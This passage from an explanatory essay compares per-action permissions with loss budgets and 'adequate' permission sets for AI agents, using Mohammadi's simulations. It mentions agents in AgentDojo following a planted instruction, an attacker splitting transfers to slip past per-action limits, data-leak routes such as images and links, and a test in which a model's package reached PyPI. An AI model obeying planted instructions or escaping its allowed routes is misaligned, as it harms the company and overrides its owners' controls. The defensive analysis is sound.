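The running total matters because permissions control one action at a time. In Mohammadi's example, 50 purchasing agents may each place orders of up to $50,000, and the company will accept up to $250,000 of unrecoverable loss a day. When a supplier announces a price rise, all 50 decide to buy at once. Every order is within its agent's permissions, but together they expose the company to far more loss than it will accept.

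Mohammadi simulated this 300 times. On average, a quarter of an order's value was unrecoverable, and the system charged 52% against the budget to be safe. With only the limits on individual orders, losses exceeded the company's tolerance in every run, averaging 2.4 times the tolerance, or 48 times with 1,000 agents. With the budget, losses never exceeded the tolerance. A full budget of $250,000 allows about $480,000 of orders, on which the expected loss is about $120,000, or 48% of the tolerance.

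The budget also limited an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into many small ones. The limits on individual transfers let the full amount through, but the budget let through only $459,000. Stopping all the agents once observed losses were too high worked less well. When the losses were noticed late, they reached 2.2 times the tolerance because the orders had already gone through.

The system allowed only 14% of the legitimate orders that the price rise prompted, and once the budget was spent, ordinary purchases also had to wait for it to refill. An attacker could use up the budget so that nobody else could buy anything.

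This approach also depends on setting the prices correctly. When Mohammadi set them at half their correct level, the agents exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. In another test, the event that prompted the orders also made them harder to cancel, so the average loss rose from 25% to 75% of an order's value. The system still charged 52%, and the agents exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs with no sign of a problem in the records.

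Such shared causes are probably common. Mohammadi also examined records of agents in AgentDojo that encountered the same planted instruction while doing different tasks. On average, 84% of them took the same external action. The purchasing results come from a simulation with prices the researchers chose, so they show that a running total catches what separate limits miss, but not that anyone can set the prices correctly.

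### What a limit still has to list

If nobody can list what an agent needs, listing the harm it could do may be no easier. The test designers who wrote the exercise that led Mythos 5 to PyPI could hardly have predicted that a security company's scanner would install the model's package, so a list of forbidden outcomes would almost certainly have omitted it.

A rule against using the internet would have covered that outcome even if no one had anticipated it. Limits therefore work best when they close a whole route instead of listing the harms it could allow. But routes can also be hard to list. Willison calls the ways a tool could leak data "almost limitless", and they include loading an image or showing the user a link to click. A developer who blocks only the known ones will miss some. Blocking everything except the few routes the work needs is safer, but someone has to decide which routes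 those are.

Isolating the coding assistant is still easier than applying least privilege to it. Its user has to know whether the work requires the internet and, if so, which addresses, but doesn't have to choose among 2,000 combinations of tool and repository. The two tasks become more alike as the user opens more routes.

Disclosure is a particular problem for any limit that relies on recovery. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, replace a leaked password and sometimes recover a payment, but it cannot make a leaked medical history private again or make people forget a public message they have read. For disclosures like these, only a limit that works before the data leaves is of much use. Mohammadi acknowledges that data exposure is hard to measure on the same scale as money, and suggests that a company may need separate budgets for different kinds of loss. A separate budget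 still needs a unit, and counting records would treat one about a politician's health the same as one about a customer's shoe size.

Some useful work also needs all three capabilities that the Rule of Two keeps apart. An assistant that answers a company's customers has to read strangers' messages, look up their accounts and send replies. Information-flow control can help when the replies contain only the customer's own data, because the system can let each account's details go only to that account's owner. But to handle a refund request, the system has to let a stranger's message influence a payment.

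Meta proposes having a person approve such actions. It concedes that this is hard for background agents, where approval is "disruptive or ineffective". Users who approve nearly every prompt provide weak protection, so the limit is least reliable for the tasks that need it most.

### Adequate instead of least

Despite these problems, an owner can set a limit on consequences even when no least set of permissions exists. A set of permissions is *adequate* if it lets the agent complete the task and keeps the worst harm the agent could do within the owner's limit. A task may have many adequate sets, and the owner can grant any of them.

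Removing a permission never increases the worst harm an agent could do, because the agent could already have left that permission unused. Removing unneeded permissions from an adequate set until only needed ones remain therefore produces a minimal set that is still within the limit. So an adequate set exists exactly when at least one minimal set is within the limit, whereas a least set exists only when there is exactly one minimal set.

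In the earlier example, an agent asked to let the team know that issue 745 is done can either comment on the issue or post in the team's channel. Suppose the company's limit is that an agent's messages must not reach anyone outside the company. If only staff can read the issue and the channel, then {comment}, {chat} and the set containing both permissions are all adequate. If the public can read the issue, only {chat} is adequate. The task has no least set of permissions in either case, but the company can still grant an adequate one.

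A task can also have a least set of privileges but no adequate set. If a user asks an agent to publish the customer list, for example, there may be only one way to do it, and so a least set. Least privilege would allow the agent to publish the list because the task requires it, but a limit on consequences would not.

Limits also avoid some of the problem of weights, because an owner who sets separate limits for money and data can check each one without converting between them. The owner still has to choose the limits well. In Mohammadi's simulation, a budget equal to the company's tolerance was safe, but one twice as large let the agents exceed that tolerance in up to 33% of runs.

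A company can also set a limit before it knows what tasks an agent will be given, which is a considerable advantage with a general-purpose agent. For example, it can decide that no unsupervised session will combine text from strangers, private data and outside communication, whatever users later ask for. Tasks that need all three will fail or go to a person, and the company can learn from those failures where its limit is too tight.

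The drawback is that the limit stays the same when the task is trivial. An agent that corrects one spelling mistake is allowed to do as much harm as one that rebuilds the whole project. When narrower permissions are easy to name, as for the issue summary, granting only those reduces the possible harm well below the limit with no loss to the user.
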